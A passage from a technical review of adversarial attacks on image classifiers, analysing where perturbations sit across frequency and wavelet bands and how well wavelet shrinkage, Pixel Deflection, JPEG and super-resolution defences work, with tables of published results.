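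The PGD perturbations against it were concentrated in the low frequencies, and the average spectrum for CIFAR-10 showed the square outline of the filter. Huang and colleagues concluded that an attacker with access to the network's weights will perturb the frequencies the network is sensitive to. They also measured how often each network erred when they added noise at a single frequency, and the results agreed with this conclusion. The Tiny ImageNet classifier was much more vulnerable at low frequencies, while the CIFAR classifiers were vulnerable at both low and high frequencies.

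Learning to ignore fine detail did not make the network robust:

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.43% | 0.0% |
| Training on low frequencies only | 92.03% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial training | 81.98% | 51.69% |

Adversarial training, in the last row, attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. It also makes the network rely on low frequencies, but the middle row shows that this reliance is not enough to explain the network's robustness. The middle row also suggests that discarding the level-1 detail and retraining the classifier on what remains will not solve the problem. Xiong and colleagues instead conclude from the literature they surveyed that networks should be trained on images with a diverse range of frequencies, so that they do not acquire a bias an attacker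 can use.

### Cosine similarity in wavelet packet bands

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, used wavelet packets to locate perturbations more finely. They attacked four convolutional networks with FGSM and PGD, using 1,000 images from each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In each band, they computed the cosine similarity between the wavelet-packet coefficients of the clean and attacked images, and interpreted a low similarity as a large perturbation.

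Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. If the perturbation is orthogonal to the image within a band, the similarity is

$$\cos\theta_b=\sqrt{\frac{\|X_b\|^2}{\|X_b\|^2+\|D_b\|^2}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\|D_b\|^2}{\|X_b\|^2}=\frac{1}{\cos^2\theta_b}-1 .$$

If a perturbation has an energy of 1 in each of two bands, and the image has an energy of 100 in the first and 1 in the second, the cosine similarity is 0.995 in the first band and 0.707 in the second. The similarity is lower in the second band only because the image is weaker there. Cosine similarity therefore measures the perturbation's energy relative to the image's, and cannot show where most of the perturbation lies. It also contains no information about the classifier.

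Zhang and colleagues give two different locations for the perturbations. Their abstract places significant perturbations in "the high-frequency components of low-frequency bands", while their conclusion places most perturbations in "the lower-frequency components of high-frequency bands". The band labels are the likely source of the confusion. Each label is a string of letters, with $a$ for a low-pass split and $d$ for a high-pass one, and the lowest similarities were in the bands labelled $da$, $daa$ and $dad$. The paper describes $da$ as the high-pass part of $a$, but the numbers fit better if the letters give the splits in order from left to right, which makes $da$ the low-pass part of $d$.

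For an orthogonal perturbation, the similarity in a band must lie between the similarities in the two bands it splits into. The average similarity for $d$ was 0.783, which is between those for $da$ (0.676) and $dd$ (0.823), as it should be if those are the two halves of $d$. In the paper, the halves are given as $ad$ (0.927) and $dd$, but both of these averages are higher than the one for $d$.

The second step is to undo the reversal of frequencies that downsampling causes in a high-pass band. The low-pass part of $d$ then contains the *highest* frequencies in the image. With the third-level bands in that order, the averages that Zhang and colleagues report look like this (the last column applies the formula above to each average, so it is approximate):

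| Band label | Nominal frequency, cycles per pixel | Average cosine similarity | Implied relative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | 0 to 1/16 | 0.9996 | 0.0008 |
| aad | 1/16 to 1/8 | 0.9713 | 0.06 |
| add | 1/8 to 3/16 | 0.9385 | 0.14 |
| ada | 3/16 to 1/4 | 0.8994 | 0.24 |
| dda | 1/4 to 5/16 | 0.8506 | 0.38 |
| ddd | 5/16 to 3/8 | 0.7702 | 0.69 |
| dad | 3/8 to 7/16 | 0.6915 | 1.09 |
| daa | 7/16 to 1/2 | 0.6473 | 1.39 |

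The similarity falls with each step up in frequency. Such a regular decline would be unlikely if the paper interpreted the labels correctly. A perturbation with a flat spectrum would produce this pattern in photographs whose energy decreases with frequency, so the study probably confirms the result of Yin and colleagues instead of overturning it. In the highest band, the perturbation has more energy than the image.

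So for attacks of this kind on networks with ordinary training, the average image and the average perturbation behave as the first premise requires. The premise also holds on ImageNet, even though Maiya and colleagues found that networks there respond mainly to low and middle frequencies. Under PGD against the convolutional network ResNet-50, the similarity in the highest band was 0.65 on ImageNet and 0.76 on CIFAR-10. The premise is compatible with what Maiya and colleagues found because it concerns the perturbation's relative energy, while their finding concerns its effect on the network. An ImageNet perturbation can stand out most in fine detail that contributes little to the error.

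### Deleting bands from a perturbation

Filtering an attacked image and checking whether the classifier recovers is an imperfect test of which bands cause the wrong label, because filtering also damages the picture. When Huang and colleagues removed roughly the level-1 detail from clean CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 94.43% to 46.71%. Maiya and colleagues make the related objection that low frequencies are too closely tied to the labels for anyone to run the opposite test by blocking them.

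*On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* (2020) describes an experiment that filtered only the perturbation, not the image. Niu, Yang and colleagues computed PGD perturbations for 10,000 ImageNet images against ResNet-152, used a one-level DWT to split each perturbation into LL, LH, HL and HH bands, deleted some of the bands, and added the rest to the original image. No real purifier can do this, since it would need to know the exact perturbation. The results are an upper limit on what deleting those bands can achieve.

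Niu and colleagues deleted wavelet subbands from adversarial perturbations and measured the accuracy of a classifier that got about 79% of clean images right. With $\varepsilon = 8$ on the 0–255 scale, deleting LH, HL or HH left accuracy at 0%, and deleting LL raised it to 2%. With $\varepsilon = 1$, deleting LL gave only 18%, and deleting any one detail band gave at most 2%. Deleting all three detail bands together did not restore accuracy either. Accuracy recovered to 70–72% only when they deleted LL, LH and HL, so that only HH remained in the perturbation.

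If the perturbation's spectrum were flat, HH and LL would each hold a quarter of its energy. But the diagonal detail in HH did little harm by itself, while deleting LL helped more than deleting any single detail band. However the energy was distributed, the harmful content was redundant across bands, so when one was missing, the others were mostly still enough to cause errors. Niu and colleagues saw the same redundancy among pixels. Erasing a random 80% of an FGSM perturbation with $\varepsilon = 8$ raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%.

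### Perturbations made for a chosen band

Deleting parts of an existing perturbation shows what that attack happened to put in each band. It does not show what an attacker could put there. Anshumaan, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *WaveTransform*, optimised perturbations for chosen sub-bands, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The attacked networks were ResNet-50 for the first two datasets below and a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing:

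| Perturbed sub-bands | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 94.38% | 75.29% | 87.88% |
| LL | 3.11% | 0.01% | 59.04% |
| LH | 7.10% | 0.01% | 78.51% |
| HL | 6.56% | 0.01% | 72.73% |
| HH | 13.77% | 0.54% | 80.56% |
| LH, HL and HH | 1.03% | 0.01% | 70.04% |
| All four | 0.16% | 0.01% | 58.36% |

On Tiny ImageNet, perturbing any one of LL, LH or HL alone reduced accuracy from 75.29% to 0.01%, and perturbing HH alone was nearly as effective. An attack that concentrates on the diagonal detail in HH can therefore be very harmful, even though that detail was almost harmless in the perturbations of Niu and colleagues. The two experiments used different datasets and networks, however. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, LL was the most damaging single band and HH the least.

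The perturbations were not strictly confined to their intended bands, because each began as random noise over the whole image and the method clipped pixel values, which moves some energy between bands. The LL result therefore does not prove that a perturbation with nothing in the detail bands would work equally well. But Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise is much less effective than an optimised perturbation, so the noise is unlikely to explain a fall to 0.01%.

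Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar ranking with an attack that could only query the classifier. The attack succeeded on 95.5% of images when restricted to the lowest of their eight packet bands, and on 63.7% when restricted to the band labelled $daa$, where it also needed larger perturbations (an average L2 norm of 2.20, against 1.79). The lowest band, which has the highest cosine similarity and where the perturbation is least conspicuous, was therefore the most useful single band to the attacker. Attacking all three tested bands together succeeded on 99.5% of images.

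### Low-frequency perturbations

Yin and colleagues had evidence that low-frequency perturbations could cause errors before anyone optimised them to do so. They added one pure wave at a time to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each wave with an L2 norm of 4, and recorded the error rate at every frequency. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the very lowest frequencies. The waves were not optimised, but they were large, since an L-infinity limit of 8/255 permits an L2 norm of at most 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. If an arbitrary wave at a moderately low frequency causes errors, a search among low-frequency perturbations should find smaller ones that do the same. Yin and colleagues therefore advised against expecting robustness from JPEG compression or any other method that specifically removes high frequencies.

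Maiya and colleagues found that people could not perceive perturbations restricted to low frequencies on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. For larger images, they dispute the common reply that low-frequency changes are too easy to see for an attacker who wants to remain unnoticed.

Perturbations at coarse scales are the real exception to the first premise, because a photograph has so much energy at those scales that the change is tiny by comparison. Suppose an attacker shifts every pixel of a greyscale image by 4 on the 0–255 scale, in a pattern smooth enough to fall entirely into LL. The energy of the change is 16 per pixel. If the root-mean-square pixel value is 120, the image has an energy of 14,400 per pixel, nearly all of it in LL, so the relative energy is about 0.001. The same change placed in HH, where an image might have an energy of 10 per pixel, would have a relative energy of 1.6.

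### Networks with adversarial training

Adversarial training also moves perturbations toward low frequencies, without any restriction on the attacker. When Yin and colleagues repeated their PGD measurement on an adversarially trained network, the average perturbation's spectrum was no longer flat but concentrated at low frequencies, resembling that of natural images. This is close to the worst case for a defender who relies on frequency. If the perturbation's energy were exactly proportional to the image's in every band, no band would be more useful for defense than another.

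Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) report somewhat less discouraging measurements in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*. At each frequency, they averaged the logarithm of the Fourier amplitude over 1,000 images before and after an attack, then took the difference. When the attack targeted an ordinary network, the attacked images had clearly more amplitude at high frequencies. This excess was smaller but still present when the target was adversarially trained, and more of the change lay at low and middle frequencies.

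Chen and colleagues also built hybrid CIFAR-10 images by combining the frequencies below a cutoff from the attacked version with those above it from the clean version, or the reverse. Each hybrid keeps the full range of frequencies, so blurring cannot affect the result. The middle and high frequencies of the attacked images caused most of the errors in the ordinary ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies caused most of them in the adversarially trained one.

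How far the shift goes again depends on the dataset. Maiya and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network was most vulnerable to high-frequency attacks and the adversarially trained one to low-frequency attacks. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, ordinary networks were already more vulnerable to low-frequency attacks. Adversarial training concentrated the gradients further towards low frequencies and improved robustness across the spectrum, but low frequencies remained the weaker end.

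Adversarial training also makes networks more vulnerable to noise at the lowest frequencies. When Yin and colleagues added random noise confined to a 3 × 3 square of frequencies around zero, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network did better on high-frequency noise.

### Transformers and vision-language models

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Chen and colleagues also compared four such networks with three vision transformers (ViT, Swin and DeiT). They passed clean and attacked images through the same low-pass filter and gradually let in higher frequencies. The convolutional networks' accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images first rose to about 40% as the picture became clearer, then fell to zero as more of the perturbation came through. The accuracy gap between clean and attacked images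 started near zero and widened only at middle and high frequencies. For the transformers, there was already a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points at low frequencies. Chen and colleagues concluded that attacks on convolutional networks work through middle and high frequencies, and attacks on transformers through low and middle ones. They found the same difference on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and with FGSM, C&W and the ensemble attack AutoAttack as well as PGD.

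The inference for convolutional networks is weaker than it looks, because a perturbation cannot lower the accuracy of a network that already fails on the blurred *clean* image. When Huang and colleagues kept only the lowest quarter of the frequencies in each direction, their ordinary ResNet-18 classified 17.93% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 10% for random guessing. On Tiny ImageNet it managed 2.98%, so the low-frequency part of the perturbation could not have lowered accuracy by more than three percentage points, however harmful it was. This may be why Chen and colleagues found little low-frequency effect on Tiny ImageNet, while Huang and colleagues found that it dominated when they filtered the perturbation but left the image intact. Some of the difference between the architectures may also come from transformers coping better with blur.

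Other work suggests that transformers are sensitive to coarse structure. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, cites experiments with frequency-selective attacks in which vision transformers relied strongly on low-frequency phase. The phase of a wave is its position in the image. ViT, DeiT and Swin were more vulnerable to small changes of phase than the convolutional ResNet. A small change in the phase of a coarse wave shifts light and dark regions slightly without changing the image's energy at that frequency, so a defender who compares only the total energy in each band would have difficulty detecting it.

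Two recent studies of vision-language models seem to contradict each other. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) examines CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions. CLIP's internal representation of a clean or randomly noisy image stayed stable under strong low-pass filtering, while its representation of an attacked image changed abruptly once the filter removed middle and high frequencies. Attacks restricted to low frequencies were inefficient. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), however, reports that PGD worked about equally well at low and high frequencies. The attacks succeeded 79.0% and 82.3% of the time, respectively, and flipped the model's prediction in 95.5% and 94.8% of cases.

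The two results can both be right. An attack on CLIP that can use any frequency may favour middle and high frequencies because a change of a given size has the most effect there, while an attack restricted to low frequencies may still succeed if it is allowed a large enough perturbation. If so, a filter that removes fine detail would weaken the usual attacks on such a model, but an attacker could get around it with low-frequency changes if the size limit allowed.

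## Removing perturbations by shrinking wavelet coefficients

Deleting a sub-band removes both the perturbation and the photograph's detail in that band. Shrinkage is more selective because it treats each coefficient according to its size. It either sets small detail coefficients to zero or moves all detail coefficients towards zero, and the inverse transform then rebuilds the image. Researchers developed the method to remove random noise from images, and designers of adversarial defences borrowed it.

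Shrinkage works on random noise because photographs and noise distribute their energy differently within a band. Mallat found that most of a photograph's detail coefficients are close to zero and a few are large. White noise has the same expected energy in every coefficient. Suppose a band has 100 coefficients, five with a magnitude of 40 and the rest zero, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 adds an average energy of 4 to each, or 400 units in total. Setting every coefficient with a magnitude below 6 to zero removes nearly all the noise from the 95 empty positions and leaves the five large coefficients and their noise unchanged, so about 30 of the 400 units remain.

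### Hard and soft thresholding

There are two common ways to apply a threshold $t$ to a coefficient $c$:

$$\eta_{\text{hard}}(c)=\begin{cases}c & \text{if } |c|>t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \eta_{\text{soft}}(c)=\operatorname{sign}(c)\,\max(|c|-t,\,0)$$

Hard and soft thresholding both set coefficients with magnitude below a threshold $t$ to zero. Hard thresholding leaves the other coefficients unchanged, while soft thresholding moves them towards zero by $t$. With $t = 4$, a coefficient of 3 becomes 0 under either rule, and a coefficient of 12 stays at 12 under the hard rule but falls to 8 under the soft one.

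Soft thresholding therefore always changes the image at least as much as hard thresholding with the same $t$. In the example with 100 coefficients, it would leave an error of about 200 units, because it takes 6 off each of the five large coefficients. But real photographs also have many coefficients of intermediate size. Chang, Yu and Vetterli (2000), in *Adaptive Wavelet Thresholding for Image Denoising and Compression*, found that soft thresholding gave clearly lower errors on four test photographs than the best possible hard threshold. Hard thresholding also leaves abrupt artefacts, because it is discontinuous at $t$.

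The discontinuity in hard thresholding matters more when the noise is adversarial. If an attacker raises a clean coefficient from 3.9 to 4.1, hard thresholding with $t = 4$ maps the two values to 0 and 4.1, so a difference of 0.2 grows to 4.1. Soft thresholding maps them to 0 and 0.1. With a fixed threshold, soft thresholding never increases the difference between a clean coefficient and an attacked one, so in an orthonormal transform it cannot increase the L2 distance between the two images either.

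### Choosing the threshold

If the threshold is too low, the noise survives, and if it is too high, the picture blurs. The statisticians David Donoho and Iain Johnstone proposed the universal threshold

$$t=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $N$ is the number of samples, here the pixels. (Some papers on adversarial defences call $\sigma$ a variance, which would give the threshold the wrong units.) The largest of $N$ independent Gaussian values rarely exceeds this level by much, so the threshold removes almost all of the noise. For a 224 × 224 image it is $4.65\sigma$, or 9.3 when $\sigma = 2$. Because it grows with the number of pixels, it can become unnecessarily large. Chang and colleagues note that VisuShrink, the method that uses this threshold, produces overly smooth images.

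Their own method, BayesShrink, applies soft thresholding with a separate threshold for each detail band:

$$t_b=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_{X,b}},$$

where $\sigma_{X,b}$ is the standard deviation of the clean image's coefficients in band $b$. They derived it by modelling the clean coefficients with the same family of peaked distributions that Mallat had fitted, adding Gaussian noise, and looking for the soft threshold with the lowest expected squared error. There is no exact formula for the best threshold, but this simple ratio comes within 5% of the lowest possible error over the range of shapes that photographs usually have.

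The ratio is larger where the noise dominates than where the image does. With $\sigma = 2$, the threshold is 4 in a smooth band whose clean coefficients have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.5 in a textured band whose clean coefficients have a standard deviation of 8. If an attacker adds 8 to a coefficient whose clean value is zero, as the checkerboard did to the HH coefficient of the sky, BayesShrink reduces the 8 to 4 in the smooth band but only to 7.5 in the textured one. The universal threshold of 9.3 would remove the perturbation in both bands, along with most of the texture.

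A defender doesn't have the clean image, so BayesShrink estimates both $\sigma$ and $\sigma_{X,b}$ from the noisy image. Half of all zero-mean Gaussian values have a magnitude below $0.6745\sigma$, so dividing the median magnitude in the finest HH band by 0.6745 gives an estimate of $\sigma$. A few large coefficients from edges barely affect the median. If the noise is independent of the image, their variances add, so subtracting $\sigma^2$ from the mean squared coefficient of a band gives an estimate of $\sigma_{X,b}^2$. If the result is zero or negative, BayesShrink sets the whole band to zero.

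Shrinkage normally leaves the LL coefficients unchanged, so any perturbation in them remains. These coefficients are local averages of brightness, which do not cluster around zero, so a small value does not indicate noise. Using more levels of decomposition lets shrinkage act on coarser detail, but BayesShrink shrinks that detail less. In a photograph with a $1/f^2$ spectrum, the standard deviation of the coefficients doubles from each level to the next coarser one, so the threshold halves. BayesShrink thus behaves like a mild low-pass filter whose strength depends on the image.

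It also ignores location within a band. If a quarter of a band's coefficients come from a tweed jacket with a standard deviation of 8, and the rest from a sky with a standard deviation of 1, the band has a standard deviation of 4.1 and gets a threshold of 0.98. The sky alone would get a threshold of 4. The jacket's texture therefore lets more of a perturbation in the sky survive. Chang and colleagues mention that in other work they greatly improved denoising by letting the threshold vary from one coefficient to the next.

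### When an opponent chooses the noise

Unlike Gaussian noise, an adversarial perturbation depends on both the image and the classifier, as Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, so no preset noise model describes it. This weakens the theory behind shrinkage. Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018), in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, cite Donoho's proof that soft thresholding is optimal in the minimax sense, meaning that it keeps the error on the worst possible image as low as it can. But that error is averaged over random noise, and a defender would need a guarantee for the worst possible noise.

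An attacker can help a perturbation survive shrinkage by concentrating its energy in a few coefficients. For example, 64 coefficients of 4 and four coefficients of 16 both have an energy of 1,024. If the clean coefficients are zero, soft thresholding with $t = 4$ removes the 64 small ones but only reduces the four large ones to 12, which leaves 56% of their energy. An L-infinity limit of $\varepsilon$ restricts this tactic at fine scales, since no Haar coefficient at level 1 can change by more than $2\varepsilon$. The maximum change rises to $8\varepsilon$ at level 3, where BayesShrink's thresholds are also usually lower.

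The attacker can also hide changes among the image's own large coefficients. Suppose a clean coefficient at the edge of a roof is 20, and the attacker raises it to 23. With $t = 4$, soft thresholding turns these values into 16 and 19, so the difference of 3 remains. It would remove the same change to a zero coefficient. Shrinkage therefore removes perturbations mainly from the smooth parts of an image. An attack that follows the classifier's gradient isn't restricted to those parts, although it may not specifically target edges either.

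An attacker can also manipulate the estimate of $\sigma$. If the attacker leaves the finest HH band alone, the perturbation doesn't affect the median in that band, and all the thresholds are too low. When the image dominates a band, halving the estimate of $\sigma$ cuts the band's BayesShrink threshold to about a quarter. A defender can avoid this by fixing $\sigma$ in advance, but a fixed value will suit some attacks better than others.

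Denoising minimises squared error, but an image with low squared error may still contain enough of the perturbation to mislead the classifier. Niu and colleagues' experiments showed that classifiers can continue to misclassify images after most of a perturbation is removed.

### Pixel Deflection

The best-known test of shrinkage as a defence is in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018), which introduced Pixel Deflection, a defence that includes a wavelet shrinkage step. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, reduced its accuracy to 0% in an independent white-box evaluation, so the defence is now mainly of historical interest. The original measurements remain useful because Prakash and colleagues tested the wavelet step separately, against attackers who did not know about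 the defence.

Pixel Deflection first damages the image slightly by picking a pixel at random, favouring the background over the main object, and replacing it with another pixel from a small neighbourhood. It does this 100 times, which affects about 0.1% of the pixels. It then separates brightness from colour, applies a Haar transform, shrinks the coefficients with BayesShrink and rebuilds the image. The wavelet step is meant to soften both the perturbation and the damage from the replaced pixels.

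Prakash and colleagues used 300 ImageNet images to choose settings for the defence, including a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.04, and tested it on 1,000 others with ResNet-50. They measured accuracy only on the 76% of test images that the network classified correctly before any attack, so the accuracy without attack or defence is 100% by construction.

Prakash and colleagues used JPEG compression as their baseline, since it also removes small coefficients. JPEG divides each DCT coefficient of an 8 × 8 block by a fixed step and rounds the result to a whole number, so any coefficient smaller than half a step becomes zero. Prakash and colleagues object that these steps don't depend on the content of the image, and that the rounding also alters the large coefficients that carry its important features. Chang and colleagues had found a similar problem in their own wavelet compressor, where rounding the remaining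 coefficients added visible noise.

The table gives accuracy for four of the six attacks. BIM is the attack that Prakash and colleagues call IGSM.

| Attack | No defence | JPEG | Wavelet shrinkage | Pixel replacement | Replacement and shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 100% | 96.1% | 98.7% | 97.4% | 98.9% |
| FGSM | 20.0% | 49.1% | 40.6% | 79.7% | 81.5% |
| BIM | 14.1% | 49.1% | 31.2% | 82.4% | 83.7% |
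| DeepFool | 26.3% | 67.8% | 61.1% | 86.3% | 90.3% |
| C&W | 4.8% | 85.5% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 98.0% |

Shrinkage alone was an excellent defence against C&W but a poor one against FGSM and BIM. A likely reason is that C&W minimises the change, so unless the attacker asks for a confident error, the image ends up only just across the decision boundary. Removing a small part of the perturbation can then be enough to bring it back. Perturbation size does not explain why shrinkage worked better against C&W than BIM, because the C&W perturbations were slightly larger (a normalised L2 size of 0.04, compared with 0.03 for BIM).

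Without pixel replacement, JPEG did better than wavelet shrinkage on every attack except C&W, five of the six. In a separate comparison with pixel replacement, wavelet shrinkage corrected 94.8% of the errors from DeepFool and 76.9% of those from FGSM, while a DCT-based step corrected 87.4% and 73.7%. Prakash and colleagues say that wavelet denoising gives better results than the block DCT, but these results support that claim only when pixels are replaced first.

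Shrinkage added only 1 to 4 percentage points to the results of pixel replacement against these attacks. The figures for the full defence also come from majority votes over ten runs. Against C&W, a single run reached 92.7%, compared with 98.0% for the vote.

Pixel Deflection corrected most FGSM errors by replacing 0.1% of the pixels, but Niu and colleagues found that erasing a random 80% of an FGSM perturbation hardly helped. These results are hard to reconcile. The networks and perturbation sizes differed, and replacing pixels also adds noise, which may matter more than the small part of the perturbation it removes. Whatever the explanation, most of Pixel Deflection's success is not evidence about wavelets, because it comes from replacing pixels.

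The choice of threshold had a large effect. Prakash and colleagues compared four rules for choosing it, applying each after the same pixel replacement. One rule, SureShrink, chooses a threshold for each band by estimating the squared error from the noisy coefficients, and sometimes uses the universal threshold instead.

| Step after pixel replacement | Clean images | FGSM | BIM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
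| None | 97.4% | 79.7% | 82.4% | 95.4% |
| Hard thresholding | 39.5% | 35.9% | 42.5% | 36.8% |
| VisuShrink (universal threshold) | 96.1% | 63.8% | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| SureShrink | 92.1% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 92.8% |
| BayesShrink | 98.9% | 81.5% | 83.7% | 98.0% |

BayesShrink was the only rule that improved accuracy over pixel replacement alone in every test, on clean images and against all six attacks. SureShrink gained 1.4 points against DeepFool but lost accuracy on clean images and against C&W. The universal threshold cut accuracy on FGSM images by 16 points. It removed more of the perturbation than BayesShrink in most bands, but evidently also removed too much of the image.

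Hard thresholding reduced accuracy on clean images to 39.5%, which is puzzling because it keeps more of the image than soft thresholding does at the same threshold. A much higher threshold is a more plausible cause than the rule itself. The gap of nearly seven points between SureShrink and BayesShrink on clean images is also larger than their denoising performance would suggest, since Chang and colleagues found that BayesShrink's squared error was at most about 8% lower than SureShrink's. Either the implementations differed from theirs, or small differences in squared error can substantially affect a classifier's accuracy.

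### Shrinkage followed by super-resolution

Mustafa and colleagues combined the same kind of shrinkage with super-resolution, in which a neural network enlarges an image and fills in plausible fine detail. BayesShrink first removes as much of the perturbation as it can, and then a network called EDSR doubles the image's width and height. EDSR was trained on high-quality photographs, so it should replace adversarial detail with natural detail.

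They tested the defence on 5,000 ImageNet images that each classifier had originally labelled correctly. The attackers were again oblivious. The results for Inception-v3, a convolutional network, include an attack not yet covered here, DI²FGSM. It is a version of BIM that randomly resizes and pads the image during the attack so that the perturbation transfers better to other networks.

| Attack | No defence | JPEG | Shrinkage | Super-resolution | Shrinkage and super-resolution |
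|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 100% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 31.7% | 62.3% | 57.3% | 92.6% | 94.2% |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 30.5% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| BIM | 11.4% | 77.5% | 76.4% | 95.9% | 96.2% |
| C&W | 0.8% | 80.5% | 76.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| DI²FGSM | 1.4% | 2.1% | 18.3% | 57.2% | 67.9% |

Super-resolution provided most of the benefit, as Mustafa and colleagues acknowledge. Adding shrinkage gained less than one point against BIM and C&W, but 6 points against the larger FGSM perturbation and nearly 11 against DI²FGSM.

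The row for FGSM with ε = 10 is the clearest evidence against relying on shrinkage alone. Mustafa and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.04, which is about 10 on the 0–255 scale if brightness runs from 0 to 1 in their program. The denoiser was therefore set for noise of about the right strength, but accuracy rose by only two points. In smooth regions, a threshold suited to such noise should remove almost all of the perturbation's finest detail. The perturbation left in LL and in textured areas must still have been enough to mislead the network.

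The results under DI²FGSM show how much the other results depend on fragile perturbations. The attacker knew nothing about wavelets or JPEG and only searched for a perturbation that would survive random resizing. The attack still defeated JPEG almost completely, and accuracy with shrinkage was 18.3%, compared with 76.4% under BIM. A version that also carries momentum from one attack step to the next reduced the full defence's accuracy to 31.7%.

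Super-resolution may also succeed partly because of this fragility. On a separate set of 1,000 images, Mustafa and colleagues enlarged attacked images by repeating each pixel, which adds no learned detail. Accuracy under C&W rose from 0.3% to 82.5%, compared with 90.5% for super-resolution. Even enlarging the images by bilinear interpolation and shrinking them back, which should change them only slightly, raised accuracy to 41.9%. Much of the recovery from C&W therefore came from disturbing the image in almost any way. Learned detail helped more against FGSM with ε = 10, where repeating pixels gave 52.9% accuracy and super-resolution gave 69.8%.

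Mustafa and colleagues also attacked their own defence with full knowledge of the denoiser and the super-resolution network. Accuracy under BIM fell from 90.1% to 30.7%. With a different adaptive attack and a smaller perturbation limit, they reported a drop of only 8.9%. The two results leave the strength of the defence against an informed attacker very uncertain. The 30.7% accuracy is the safer guide because a defence should be judged by the best attack on it.

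### The cost to clean images

The second premise of the case for wavelet defences is that a classifier doesn't need what a fixed filter removes. Accuracy on clean images tests this directly. Shaham and colleagues also measured it, applying several filters to 1,000 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. They did not retrain the classifiers, and they included the images that the networks had misclassified from the start.

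| Study and classifier | No filter | Wavelet shrinkage | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 100% | 98.7% | 96.1% |
| Mustafa and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 100% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| Mustafa and colleagues, Inception-v3 | 100% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Mustafa and colleagues, Inception ResNet-v2 | 100% | 94.0% | 95.5% |
| Shaham and colleagues, Inception-v3 | 95.6% | 91.1% | 88.3% |
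| Shaham and colleagues, Inception-v4 | 96.7% | 94.1% | 91.2% |

Shrinkage lowered accuracy on clean images by between 1 and 7 points. The first two rows used the same type of network, threshold rule and value of $\sigma$, but the losses were 1.3 and 7.3 points. No attack was involved, so the difference must come from the images or from details of the implementation, such as the number of levels. Results for the full Pixel Deflection method also differ. Prakash and colleagues reported 98.9% accuracy on clean images, while Mustafa and colleagues ran the published code and got 92.7%. Given these differences, it would be unwise to treat the smallest loss as typical.

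JPEG damaged clean images more than shrinkage did in two of the studies and slightly less in the third. Its effect depends on the quality setting. Shaham and colleagues chose the settings of every filter to give the best defence against oblivious attackers, which for JPEG meant a quality of only 23%. With these settings, JPEG was usually the better defence and soft thresholding came second, but the order reversed at large FGSM perturbations. Soft thresholding also did less damage to clean images. The difference between wavelets and JPEG therefore depends partly on how much detail each is set to remove. On attacked images alone, JPEG did better against most of the attacks in these studies, but shrinkage did better against C&W in Prakash and colleagues' tests and against DI²FGSM in Mustafa and colleagues' tests.

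When attacks are rare, losing a few percentage points of accuracy on clean images can outweigh the benefit of the defence. Suppose an attacker uses C&W to alter 100 of 10,000 images that an undefended ResNet-50 would label correctly. Based on Mustafa and colleagues' figures, shrinkage would restore the correct label for about 79 of the attacked images but cause errors on about 720 of the clean ones. It would reduce total errors only if attacks made up more than about 8.5% of the inputs. When shrinkage is combined with super-resolution on Inception-v3, the break-even point is about 3%. A defender who fears a few serious errors more than many harmless ones may still use the defence. Another option is to purify only the images that a detector flags, which leaves most clean images unchanged but does nothing for attacks the detector misses.

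Removing fine detail lowers accuracy more on small images. Shaham and colleagues also discarded all the level-1 detail and enlarged the remaining coarse image to its original size. Inception-v3's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 90.1%, only one point lower than with shrinkage. When Huang and colleagues removed roughly the same range of frequencies from CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary network's accuracy fell by nearly 48 points. The finest details are one or two pixels wide, which is a few hairs in a 299-pixel-wide photograph of a dog but may be an ear in a 32-pixel version.

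Retraining can restore the lost accuracy, because the classifier then learns to use the information the filter leaves. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested JPEG and several other transformations on ImageNet. Their most effective defences were image quilting, which rebuilds an image from patches of clean images, and a smoothing method called total variance minimisation. Both worked particularly well when the network had trained on transformed images. *Investigating Image Applications Based on Spatial-Frequency Transform and Deep Learning Techniques* (2020) describes a defence that trains the classifier on images with extra channels extracted by wavelets, and cleans each input with a wavelet denoiser before classification.

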